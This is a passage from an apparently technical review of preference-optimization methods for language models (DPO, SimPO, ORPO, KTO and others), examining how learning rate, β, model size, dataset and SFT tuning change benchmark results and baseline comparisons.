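For each method on the Llama models, the researchers also picked the run with the highest LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and reported that same number. This makes every method look slightly better than it would on new prompts, and methods with more runs gain more. If all settings were equally good and only sampling error separated them, the best of NCA's 36 runs would gain about 1.7 points and the best of SimPO's seven about 1.1. The true effect is smaller because all runs answer the same prompts. This selection effect can't account for a 4-point gap in SimPO's favor. Arena-Hard and MT-Bench use other prompts and show the same split.

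Each point on the chat grid comes from a single training run, with no repeats under different seeds. The mathematics scores are averages over four seeds, but the paper describes these seeds together with the settings for generating answers, which suggests that they changed the sampling and not the training. Two extra runs of each method's best setting on Llama 8B would have taken 16 to 32 GPU-days, at most 5% of the 651 that the whole project used. They would show whether ORPO's 28.25% was a lucky run. The results from the three best settings are a partial substitute for repeated runs, since settings close to each other should give similar models.

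### DPO and SimPO on Mistral after retuning

In the SimPO paper's Mistral base setting, SimPO led DPO by 6.4 points on LC win rate, its largest lead in the four original settings. Later papers reused this result. For example, *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* (2024) reprints the scores as 21.4% for SimPO and 15.1% for DPO.

The retuned models follow the same outline, with SFT of the Mistral base model on UltraChat and then preference training on UltraFeedback. SimPO scores 23.05%. DPO's score must lie between Cal-DPO's 22.48% and IPO's 24.52%, because every pairwise method beat every pointwise one and IPO scored highest. SimPO is therefore ahead of DPO by at most 0.6 points, which is at most a tenth of its 2024 lead, and may be behind by as much as 1.5 points.

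Most of this change came from DPO, whose score rose by at least 7.4 points between the two studies, while SimPO's rose by about 1.6. Gorbatovski and colleagues started from a weaker SFT model, with an LC win rate of 6.9% compared with 8.4% in the SimPO paper, so a better starting model can't explain DPO's rise. The two studies also used different SFT learning rates and sampling temperatures, but these differences applied to SimPO too, so they can't easily explain why DPO gained so much more.

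The most likely cause is DPO's β, because its best value on Mistral lies below the range that Meng and colleagues searched, while they did try the best learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁷. Proving this would require a run that changes only β in the original set-up.

SimPO's lead shrank on Llama too, from 3.8 points in the SimPO paper's Llama base setting to 0.8 on the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard error of about 1.1. Only seven hyperparameter combinations were tried for SimPO on the newer model, so a fuller search might restore some of the difference.

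SimPO keeps more of its advantage on Arena-Hard, where it has the highest score of all eight methods on both Mistral and Llama 8B. On Llama, it leads DPO by 21.5% to 19.0%, but their confidence intervals overlap. On Mistral, it scores 22.3%, 6.4 points above IPO, and their intervals don't overlap. Gorbatovski and colleagues write that after tuning all methods perform "similarly or worse than DPO", which fits the LC win rates better than the Arena-Hard scores. Arena-Hard has no length correction, so longer answers may account for part of SimPO's lead.

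## How far DPO's score moves with learning rate, β, model size and dataset

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods, each at its best settings. Mahadik and colleagues tested only DPO, varying the learning rate, β, the model and the preference data. On a 4-billion-parameter model, changing the learning rate and β moved the score by more than DPO's gain over SFT. The best settings also changed with model size and dataset, so a DPO baseline that uses settings taken from another model or dataset may be much weaker than a tuned one.

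### The grid, the data and the benchmarks

The main experiments use five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Three Llama models, at 1B, 3B and 8B, serve as a check on a second model family. The training data comes from Dolci, a collection that *Olmo 3* (2025) introduced. Each base model went through two epochs of SFT on about 1.9 million Dolci examples, then one epoch of DPO on 258,622 Dolci preference pairs.

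Mahadik and colleagues trained every model with all nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three β values (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They added settings for Qwen3, bringing the total to 10 at each of the two smallest sizes and 15 to 18 at the others. They then repeated the original nine on all five Qwen3 models with 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from the same SFT models.

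Four of the eleven benchmarks test chat: AlpacaEval 2 (with length control), Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating. Arena-Hard and MT-Bench here measure how often a model beats its own SFT checkpoint, so their scores aren't comparable with those in other papers. The other seven, which the paper calls static, have fixed answers or rules. They cover science (ARC and GPQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), common sense (HellaSwag and PIQA), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and following explicit instructions (IFEval). To average across benchmarks, the researchers express each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the mean of all settings for that model.

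Two open models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, each judged the same chat answers. For models of 1.7B and larger, the two judges' overall rankings of the nine core settings have rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. At 0.6B the correlation is −0.27, perhaps because answers from such a small model are hard to tell apart. The results below use the Qwen judge.

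### A spread of 295 Elo points at 4B

In Elo, a rating system from chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Mahadik and colleagues computed the ratings with the evaluation tool from *JudgeArena* (2026). The judge compares a model's answers with those of a pool of other models on 500 prompts per opponent, and the tool fits ratings to the results.

On Qwen3 4B, the best and worst settings are about 295 points apart. For a rating difference D, the probability that the higher-rated model wins is

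win probability = 1 / ( 1 + 10^(−D/400) ).

A 295-point gap corresponds to odds of 10^(295/400) ≈ 5.46, so the better model should win 5.46 / 6.46 = 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's whole gain over the SFT model is 176 points, which gives odds of 10^(176/400) ≈ 2.75 and an expected win rate of 73.4%. The paper reports 73.3%, probably from an unrounded rating.

The worst settings score below the SFT model. If the 176 points refer to the best setting, the worst is 119 points below the SFT model and would win only about a third of comparisons against it.

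Win rates from earlier comparisons can be converted to the same scale. A model that wins a share p of comparisons against a fixed competitor is 400 × log₁₀( p / (1 − p) ) points above it, and the gap between two models is the difference between their figures against that competitor.

| Comparison | Gap on AlpacaEval 2 | Gap in Elo points | Implied head-to-head win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-ORPO-α over Zephyr β | 0.34 (raw) | 6 | 51% |
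| DPO over ORPO, SimPO paper, Llama instruct | 11.8 (LC) | 92 | 63% |
| DPO over one-stage ORPO, Gorbatovski and colleagues | 8.6 (LC) | 98 | 64% |
| DPO over SFT, Qwen3 4B | – | 176 | 73% |
| Best over worst DPO setting, Qwen3 4B | – | 295 | 84.5% |

The conversion is rough because the prompts, judges and competitors differ. Still, the largest gaps between DPO and ORPO are only about a third of the spread among DPO's own scores.

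Suppose two methods are equally good and respond to their settings in the same way, with scores spread evenly over the 295 points. If a paper tries one random setting for each, their scores will differ by about 100 points on average, about the same gap as between DPO and one-stage ORPO in the table. If the paper tunes one method and picks a random setting for the other, the tuned method will lead by about 148 points on average, a win rate of 70%.

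The 295-point spread comes from learning rates between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 8 × 10⁻⁶ and β values between 0.01 and 0.08. These ranges aren't extreme for published work, where the DPO learning rates for Zephyr and in the ORPO paper differ by a factor of ten.

Each setting was trained only once, so chance accounts for some of the spread. If all 16 settings were equally good, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 3.5 standard deviations. For chance alone to produce a 295-point spread, repeated runs of one recipe would need a standard deviation of about 84 points, which seems far too large.

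Single-setting comparisons are still common. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO that weights tokens differently, lists one setting for each baseline. It runs DPO with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.1, which is higher than any β in Mahadik and colleagues' main grids. For SimPO, it reports that the model did not learn at the original learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, so it uses 2 × 10⁻⁶. A setting from another paper can evidently fail outright, and one that works but is far from the best is much harder to notice.

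Mahadik and colleagues did not train any models with a one-stage method. Their results show how weak a badly tuned DPO baseline can be, but not whether ORPO or ASFT is equally sensitive to tuning.

### Settings do not carry over between model sizes

The table gives the best learning rate and β for each Qwen3 model after training on Dolci.

| Qwen3 size | Best on chat benchmarks | Best on static benchmarks | Best on all eleven |
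|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 |

On chat benchmarks, the best learning rate is at least ten times higher for the two small models than for the three larger ones. The rankings of all nine core settings correlate positively between the two small models (0.70) and among the larger ones (0.48 to 0.82), but negatively between every small model and every larger one (−0.72 to −0.13). A developer who tunes on a small model to save compute could therefore choose one of the worst settings for a large one.

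To measure the cost of a poor choice, Mahadik and colleagues use normalized regret:

regret = ( best score − score of the chosen setting ) / ( best score − worst score ).

A regret of 0 means the choice was the best available setting, and 1 means it was the worst. Regret doesn't show how many points the choice lost, since the best and worst settings may have similar scores.

Among the nine core settings, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01 has the best average over all eleven benchmarks at both 0.6B and 1.7B. At 4B the same setting has a regret of 0.997, almost the worst possible, but at 8B its regret is 0.287. Size alone doesn't explain this pattern, and because each setting was run only once, an unlucky run at 4B may be part of the reason.

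Rankings can also differ between model families at similar sizes. They correlate at 0.67 between Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 1B, but at −0.67 between Qwen3 4B and Llama 3B, and at −0.40 between the two 8B models. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that, under the same series of β values, Mistral 7B's abilities changed abruptly, Llama 2 7B's changed selectively, and Qwen 1.5 7B showed smooth trade-offs. A β that is harmless for one 7B model may therefore damage another, which matters because studies often switch between Mistral and Llama.

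### From Dolci to UltraFeedback

For the larger models, changing the preference data reversed which settings were best. Each regret below is the gap, in average score over all eleven benchmarks, between the best of the nine core settings on a dataset and the setting that was best on the other dataset.

| Qwen3 size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
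|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the 8B and 14B models, the best of the nine settings on each dataset is the worst on the other. Both settings have the same ratio of learning rate to β, so the ratio alone can't determine DPO's score for these models.

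Mahadik and colleagues conclude that hyperparameters don't transfer between datasets, but the length of training changed along with the data. One epoch takes about 2,031 steps on Dolci and 469 on UltraFeedback. Learning rate times steps gives a rough limit on how far the weights can move. At 8B and 14B, this limit is almost the same for the best setting on each dataset, at 0.0020 on Dolci and 0.0019 on UltraFeedback. The larger models may need their weights to move a certain distance, in which case a shorter run needs a higher learning rate.

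Training on 60,000 Dolci pairs would separate the two explanations. If the best learning rate rose to 4 × 10⁻⁶, the number of steps would be the main cause. A developer who switches datasets usually changes the number of steps too, so the old settings are unreliable whichever explanation is right.

### Why validation loss picks poor settings

Validation loss, the DPO loss on held-out pairs, takes little compute and requires no judge model. Hong and colleagues used it to choose among epochs of their DPO baselines. In the main Qwen3 experiments on Dolci, however, choosing settings by validation loss worked about as well as choosing at random. The setting with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.53 on all eleven benchmarks, while a random pick would average about 0.5 if scores were evenly spread. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss scored worst on chat.

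The table shows how well three signals predict the final ranking on all eleven benchmarks. In the loss columns, a positive correlation means that settings with lower loss tend to score higher.

| Qwen3 size | Validation loss, all settings | Validation loss, β held fixed | Benchmark scores after 30% of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
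| 8B | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Part of the problem is that β appears in the loss, which makes comparing losses across β values misleading. A model whose log-ratio margin on some pair is 10 has a loss of 0.64 at β = 0.01 and 0.51 at β = 0.04. Mahadik and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing learning rates only within each β, but the correlations remained inconsistent, so β isn't the whole explanation.

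A deeper reason is that the loss measures how a model scores answers that other models wrote, while a chat benchmark measures the quality of the answers the model writes itself. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows in simple examples that one model can have both a lower DPO loss and a lower win rate than another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds no strong relationship between DPO loss and win rate across checkpoints of trained models. This finding bears more directly on the ORPO paper's rule, because it concerns checkpoints as well as settings.

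Other training statistics aren't reliable substitutes. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model's implicit reward is higher for the chosen answer. With β fixed, it ranked learning rates almost perfectly at 0.6B and 1.7B (correlations of 0.95 and 1.00) but poorly at the larger sizes (−0.23, −0.40 and 0.11). The margin can be misleading too. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, larger margins went with worse logical reasoning on Llama 2 7B, with a correlation of −0.91.

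Validation loss did better in one set of preliminary runs. Mahadik and colleagues used a search algorithm to minimize it, with 20 trials per Qwen3 size and differently trained SFT models. The chosen settings had an average regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks but 0.39 on chat. At 4B, the chosen learning rate was 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, 65 times the best rate for chat in the main grid.

This also limits what studies can show using held-out loss. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, tracks DPO runs by their loss on held-out pairs. A learning rate that transfers well by that measure may not transfer well for chat quality.

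### Chat and static benchmarks favor different learning rates

At 4B, the best learning rate is five times higher for the static benchmarks than for the chat benchmarks, and at 8B and 14B it is ten times higher. Five of the seven static benchmarks compare the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answer choices, so the model generates no text. A high learning rate may damage the style or coherence of long answers without changing which choice gets the highest probability, but Mahadik and colleagues did not test this explanation.

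The static average is also harder to interpret because its benchmarks often rank the settings differently. Across the Qwen3 sizes, the average correlation between pairs of static benchmarks is only −0.10 to 0.27, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for the chat benchmarks. Some disagreement is natural, since the static benchmarks cover different abilities, but it makes the "best static setting" a compromise, and replacing one or two benchmarks might change it.

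A paper can therefore find that one method is better at chat and another at knowledge or mathematics when the only real difference is the learning rate. The SimPO paper's results for DPO and ORPO show such a trade-off. Its experiment with an added SFT term is evidence that the losses themselves differ, but the learning rate could account for part of the trade-off.

Chat benchmarks don't always agree either. On Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and Elo rank the nine settings almost identically, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95, while AlpacaEval 2 correlates negatively with all three. Mahadik and colleagues suspect the cause is AlpacaEval 2's format, in which the judge gives its preference in a single token without any reasoning. This is a potential problem for Gorbatovski and colleagues, who used AlpacaEval 2 to choose their Llama 3.1 8B settings. But their final Arena-Hard scores show the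 same division between pairwise and pointwise methods, so the problem may not extend to their data and judge.

### Ranking settings early in a run

The last column of the validation-loss table suggests that tuning could take less compute. After about 600 of the 2,031 steps on Dolci, the ranking of settings already resembles the final one, though less closely for larger models. At 4B, the leading setting at that point was also the best at the end, whereas the best core setting from the 1.7B model would have given almost the worst result.

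The pattern holds on UltraFeedback. After 144 of 469 steps, the chat rankings correlate with the final ones at 0.65 to 0.85. An earlier cutoff is riskier, since the correlation at 1.7B was only 0.08 at step 96. For Llama, the setting that scored best after 20% of training was also the best at the end for 3B and 8B, and came close at 1B, with a regret of 0.145.

Training all nine core settings for 30% of an epoch and then finishing the best two takes the equivalent of 4.1 full runs instead of nine, not counting the extra evaluations. The partial runs should follow the learning-rate schedule of a full run, because the early checkpoints in this study came from full runs. The settings might rank differently in short runs whose learning rate falls to zero.

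The full search, which trained and evaluated Qwen3 8B with all nine UltraFeedback settings, took 255 H100 GPU-hours. Many research groups have access to that much compute, so a paper that claims an improvement over DPO could reasonably include such a search for its baseline.

### Best DPO learning rates side by side

The results from Mahadik and colleagues are averages over all eleven benchmarks, while those from Gorbatovski and colleagues are LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

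| Study | Model | Preference data | Learning rates tried | Best learning rate | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahadik and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B | UltraFeedback | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ (highest tried) | 0.04 |
| Mahadik and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Dolci | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ (highest tried) | 0.02 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ (highest tried) | 0.01 |
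| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ (highest tried) | 0.003 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ (lowest tried) | 0.005 |

The best learning rate on UltraFeedback is at least 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the larger Qwen3 models, 4 to 13 times higher than for Llama and Mistral. These Qwen3 models also scored best at the highest rates tried when only the chat benchmarks were counted, so the choice of benchmarks doesn't explain their high rates.

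But the two UltraFeedback grids share only one learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁶, which was the highest that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried and the lowest that Mahadik and colleagues tried. Both Llama models did best at the top of the Gorbatovski grid, so their best rates may be higher and closer to those for Qwen3. Mistral is the only model in the table that clearly did better with a low rate.

These results soften the criticism of the DPO baselines in the ORPO paper. Hong and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, only 25% above the rate that worked best for three Qwen3 models on the same kind of data. That rate is therefore not always too high, but it may have been for the older models in that paper, where DPO also ran for up to three epochs instead of one.

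The UltraFeedback results also weaken the explanation that DPO declined on the larger OPT models because the learning rate was too high for their size. Larger Qwen3 models did need lower learning rates on Dolci, but on UltraFeedback the highest rate tried was best at every size from 0.6B to 14B, so the best rate showed no sign of falling with model size within the range tested.

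## Other re-runs with tuned DPO and tuned supervised baselines

Mahadik and colleagues varied only DPO. Other teams have rerun DPO, SimPO or plain SFT under more controlled conditions than most of the papers that introduced the methods. None of these re-runs trains ORPO or ASFT from a base model, but they show how much the two-stage route can still improve. On Mistral 7B, lowering the learning rate in the SFT stage raised the final DPO model's LC win rate from 15.6% to 21.5% with the DPO settings unchanged, while the SFT model alone gained 1 point. A better SFT baseline narrows the gap to preference training on some data, but none of these studies shows that it closes the gap in general.

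### Comparisons at a single β or learning rate

Rafailov and colleagues released DPO in May 2023, but Lambert recalls that people took until about that autumn to find data and settings that made it work. The Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF progress*, about the first large DPO models, calls getting the learning rate right "clearly a necessary part of scaling DPO".

Early hyperparameter searches often covered the wrong range. In 2024 Hugging Face compared DPO, IPO and KTO on two 7B models in *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*. The team fixed the learning rate and tried ten values of β (0.01, then 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1) for each method and model, 60 runs in all. Gorbatovski and colleagues later got their best DPO results on UltraFeedback with β between 0.003 and 0.01, so nine of Hugging Face's ten values were at least ten times too high for DPO on that dataset.

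Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, compared four methods on Mistral 7B without a hyperparameter search. Every run used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a β of 0.1 and one epoch of UltraFeedback. They conclude that KTO consistently beats DPO, IPO and CPO (contrastive preference optimization, which adds an SFT loss to a DPO-like term that uses no reference model). Part of KTO's reported lead comes from a printing error. The paper gives DPO an average of 65.64 on seven reasoning tests, but the seven scores average 68.29. KTO's average is 68.83, so it leads by 0.5 points instead of 3.2.

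The shared learning rate is also effectively higher than it looks, because the batch size was only 8. One epoch therefore takes about 7,900 steps, compared with about 490 at the usual batch size of 128, so with Adam the parameters can move up to 16 times as far. All four methods scored best on MT-Bench when trained on only 1,000 to 10,000 pairs. Saeidi and colleagues infer that alignment methods need little data after SFT, but these settings may instead have overtrained the model on the full dataset.

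### Skipping SFT on Mistral

Saeidi and colleagues also ran all four methods directly on the Mistral base model. CPO's loss contains an SFT term, so its run counts as one-stage alignment. On MT-Bench, CPO and KTO came close to a model trained only with SFT on UltraChat, while DPO and IPO did worse than it did.

This pattern helps explain why Tunstall and colleagues' attempt to run DPO without SFT failed. A low learning rate could have been the whole cause there, but here all four methods had the same rate, and two of them learned to chat. The two that did worse, DPO and IPO, have purely pairwise losses, which don't teach a base model to write answers. CPO, by contrast, trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, and KTO scores each answer separately.

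On tests with fixed answers, skipping SFT seemed to help.

| Method | GSM8K: after SFT | GSM8K: from base | MMLU: after SFT | MMLU: from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 26.8 | – | 60.9 |
| DPO | 30.6 | 36.0 | 59.9 | 63.1 |
| IPO | 31.3 | 19.9 | 59.9 | 62.4 |
| CPO | 27.9 | 34.2 | 59.1 | 62.6 |
| KTO | 34.7 | 42.2 | 59.5 | 62.3 |

These gains are hard to interpret because the tables don't include the base model's scores before fine-tuning. If SFT on UltraChat made the model worse at mathematics, a run that skips SFT would score higher simply by avoiding that decline. The group's later TPO paper has the same weakness in its SFT stage.

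### DPO, SimPO and KTO at 8B and 70B

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA got the opposite result for KTO in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. They started from Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and gave each the same SFT stage. They then sampled several answers to each of 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations (the LMSYS collection) and scored them with a large reward model. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a random answer as the rejected one.

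The same reward model scored the results, which makes the test as narrow as the OPT experiments in the ORPO paper. Sun and colleagues chose this design because MT-Bench scores fluctuated so much during training that they were almost uninformative.

Their selection rule is the cleanest among the comparisons covered so far, because they picked settings and checkpoints on one set of 1,024 prompts and reported results on different prompts. At 8B they retrained each method's best setting with reshuffled data, and the table gives 95% confidence intervals over three runs. At 70B they could do only one run. All figures are win rates against the SFT model.

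| Method | 8B: LMSYS prompts | 8B: AlpacaEval prompts | 70B: LMSYS prompts | 70B: AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 71.6 ± 1.1 | 72.0 ± 1.6 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| KTO | 65.8 ± 3.0 | 62.8 ± 1.7 | 68.9 | 68.2 |

At 8B, DPO and SimPO are level. At 70B, DPO leads SimPO by 2.1 and 5.2 points. The second gap is about 2.6 times its sampling error, but some doubt remains because each method was run only once. KTO still trailed after tuning at both sizes, and its deficit grew from 5–9 points to 13–14.

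The hyperparameter search was modest. Every offline method used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ except KTO at 70B, which used 7 × 10⁻⁷. The appendix gives β ranges for the team's own losses but none specifically for DPO or SimPO.

Choices about data changed DPO's score more than switching to SimPO did. Training the 8B model on synthetic prompts instead of real ones lowered its win rate by 3.2 points on the LMSYS prompts and raised it by 1.7 on AlpacaEval's. In another experiment, two more rounds of DPO, each with fresh answers from the latest model, raised the win rate on the LMSYS prompts from 68.0% to 83.0%.

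### A lower learning rate in the SFT stage

Most of the studies described so far tuned the preference stage but not SFT. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind ASFT) tuned SFT instead. It lowered the SFT learning rate from the usual 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama 3 8B and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral 7B, and kept DPO at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ with β = 0.01. The data were UltraChat and UltraFeedback, as in the SimPO paper's base settings.

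The idea came from a derivation. The team starts from an objective that rewards matching the demonstrations and penalizes distance from the base model. With one choice of distance measure, it reduces to

β × log p(answer) − log q(answer) − a constant,

where q is the base model's probability. Since q doesn't change during training, its gradient is zero, and nothing in the SFT loss holds the model near its starting point. A lower learning rate is a crude substitute. The team also derived two SFT losses that keep a working restraint, named after the Pearson and squared Hellinger distances. The table gives LC win rates.

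| SFT stage | Llama: SFT | Llama: then DPO | Mistral: SFT | Mistral: then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 5.8 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| Lower rate | 6.3 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
| Pearson loss | 5.1 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 23.1 |
| Squared Hellinger loss | 4.8 | 19.6 | 6.5 | 23.6 |

The lower rate improved Mistral by 5.9 points and Llama by 2.1, or about five and two standard errors, based on the standard errors in Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs. The two new losses produced weaker SFT models but slightly stronger DPO models, so an SFT checkpoint's own benchmark score is a poor basis for choosing where to start DPO.

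The training software changed along with the learning rate. For the usual rate, Wang, Cheng and colleagues downloaded the models that Meng and colleagues had released, and they trained the lower-rate models themselves with different software. Re-evaluating the released models also changed some scores. The score for Mistral's SFT model dropped from 8.4% to 5.7%, although DPO's score on Mistral changed by only half a point. An SFT run at the old rate in the new software would have shown how much of the gain comes from the rate.

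If most of it does, the finding matters for the main comparison of one-stage and two-stage training. In the SimPO paper's Mistral base setting, DPO led the one-stage ORPO model by 0.4 LC points. With the lower SFT rate, DPO's lead over the same ORPO score would be 6.8 points, or a little over 6 after allowing for the small shift in evaluation. This comparison isn't fair either, because nobody retuned ORPO. But it suggests that the two methods scored about the same earlier because the SFT stage was holding DPO back.

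With the lower SFT learning rate, DPO's raw win rate on Mistral rose by 4.2 points and SimPO's by only 1.1. A lower SFT rate may therefore partly explain DPO's recovery against SimPO on Mistral in Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs, which used a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, less than a third of the usual one. A lower β had looked like the main cause of that recovery because any change in the SFT stage applied to SimPO as well.

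On Arena-Hard, the ranking of the two methods on Mistral reversed. SimPO led DPO by 22.6% to 11.7% after SFT at the usual learning rate, but trailed it by 14.9% to 21.6% after SFT at the lower one. SimPO may have fallen because it kept the settings that suited the old starting model. On Llama, SimPO's lead grew from 6.2 LC points to 9.1. That lead survived tuning of the SFT stage but might not survive tuning of DPO, whose β was still 0.01, more than three times the best value that Gorbatovski and colleagues found on Llama 3.1 8B.

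Wang, Cheng and colleagues also ran DPO on checkpoints from early in the SFT stage and found most of the benefit by step 150. At a batch size of 128, that is about 19,000 conversations, close to the 10% of UltraChat that was enough in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiment.

The paper reprints baseline scores from the SimPO paper for reference, but the two model headings appear to be swapped, so ORPO's 14.7% on Mistral is listed under Llama and its 12.2% on Llama under Mistral.

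### Does a tuned SFT baseline close the gap?

On chat benchmarks, the lower SFT learning rate widened the gap between SFT and DPO from 9.9 to 14.8 LC points on Mistral and from 11.5 to 13.1 on Llama. But these SFT models were trained only on UltraChat. A stricter baseline is SFT on the chosen answers from the preference pairs, for as long as the competing method trains on those pairs.

The closest match is a study of school mathematics by Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*. They started from the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B and built four sets of 1,097 to 1,586 solution pairs. Each pair has a correct and an incorrect solution, and the sets differ in how the model generated the solutions. On each set, they trained the model for up to five epochs with SFT (two settings, presumably on the correct solutions), ORPO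 (three settings), DPO (eight) and SimPO (six). The cells give GSM8K accuracy at the best epoch, with the average over five epochs in brackets. The instruct model scored 76.1% before training.

| How the model generated solutions | SFT | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 76.7 (74.2) | 77.6 (76.5) | 77.6 (76.8) | 80.7 (78.9) |
| Step-by-step reasoning with reflection | 76.7 (73.7) | 77.4 (77.1) | 77.6 (74.5) | 77.6 (53.0) |
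| Tree search | 76.7 (76.6) | 79.0 (77.9) | 77.8 (77.3) | 78.0 (59.7) |
| Five planned approaches per problem | 76.7 (75.7) | 77.2 (76.8) | 81.2 (79.3) | 83.2 (81.5) |

On the reflection data, the best preference method beats SFT by only 0.9 points. On the data with five planned approaches, SimPO beats SFT by 6.5 points and DPO beats it by 4.5, both well beyond the sampling error of about 1.6 points. How much preference training adds over SFT therefore depends heavily on the preference pairs, even with the model and the task fixed.

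ORPO beats SFT on all four sets, by 0.5 to 2.3 points at the best epoch and by 1.1 to 3.4 points averaged over epochs. This suggests that ORPO's penalty does more than prolong imitation, but most of these leads are small. ORPO also had the highest five-epoch average on the two sets where SimPO collapsed during training. All these runs start from an instruct model, so they test ORPO's loss as a further stage and provide little evidence about one-stage training.

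The SFT baseline is weaker than it appears because Dokmeci and colleagues chose the best epoch on the test problems, from 40 checkpoints for DPO but only 10 for SFT. If all checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, this difference alone would put DPO about 0.7 points ahead.

The larger problem is the learning rate. The team found that ORPO's recommended rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ badly degraded the model, so they ran ORPO at 5 × 10⁻⁷ or less. Yet both SFT rates, 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, are higher than the rate they rejected for ORPO. The lower SFT rate did better on MATH, a harder benchmark, with all four datasets, which suggests that even lower rates might have helped. The GSM8K score is also 76.7% in all eight combinations of SFT rate and dataset, which is odd for separate training runs.

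*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave several small models one epoch of SFT on the chosen answers of 10,000 pairs, then ran online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new answers for a judge to compare. With a strong reward model as judge, Qwen3 1.7B won only about 50–60% of comparisons against its SFT version. A 60% win rate is about 70 Elo points, well under half of DPO's 176-point gain on Qwen3 4B in Mahadik and colleagues' runs.

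With a weaker judge, the win rate often passed 90%, while accuracy on standard benchmarks could drop by more than 10 points. Oh and colleagues also saw very large differences between seeds in one of these settings, Gemma 2B trained on harmlessness data. The average change in benchmark accuracy there was −9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9, because some runs collapsed and others didn't. Variation between runs can therefore be much larger than Sun and colleagues found.

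Tuning SFT narrows the gap on some datasets but leaves a clear gap on others. None of these studies includes a full search over learning rate and epochs for SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen answers, which is the baseline most needed to test ORPO's original claims.

### Methods that adapt β or the margin

If tuning matters this much, a method that sets its own constants would be valuable. β-DPO and ε-DPO adjust β during training. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, propose RMiPO, which keeps SimPO's loss but calculates the margin γ separately for each pair:

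γ = γ_min + ( γ_max − γ_min ) × e^( −max(0, D) ).

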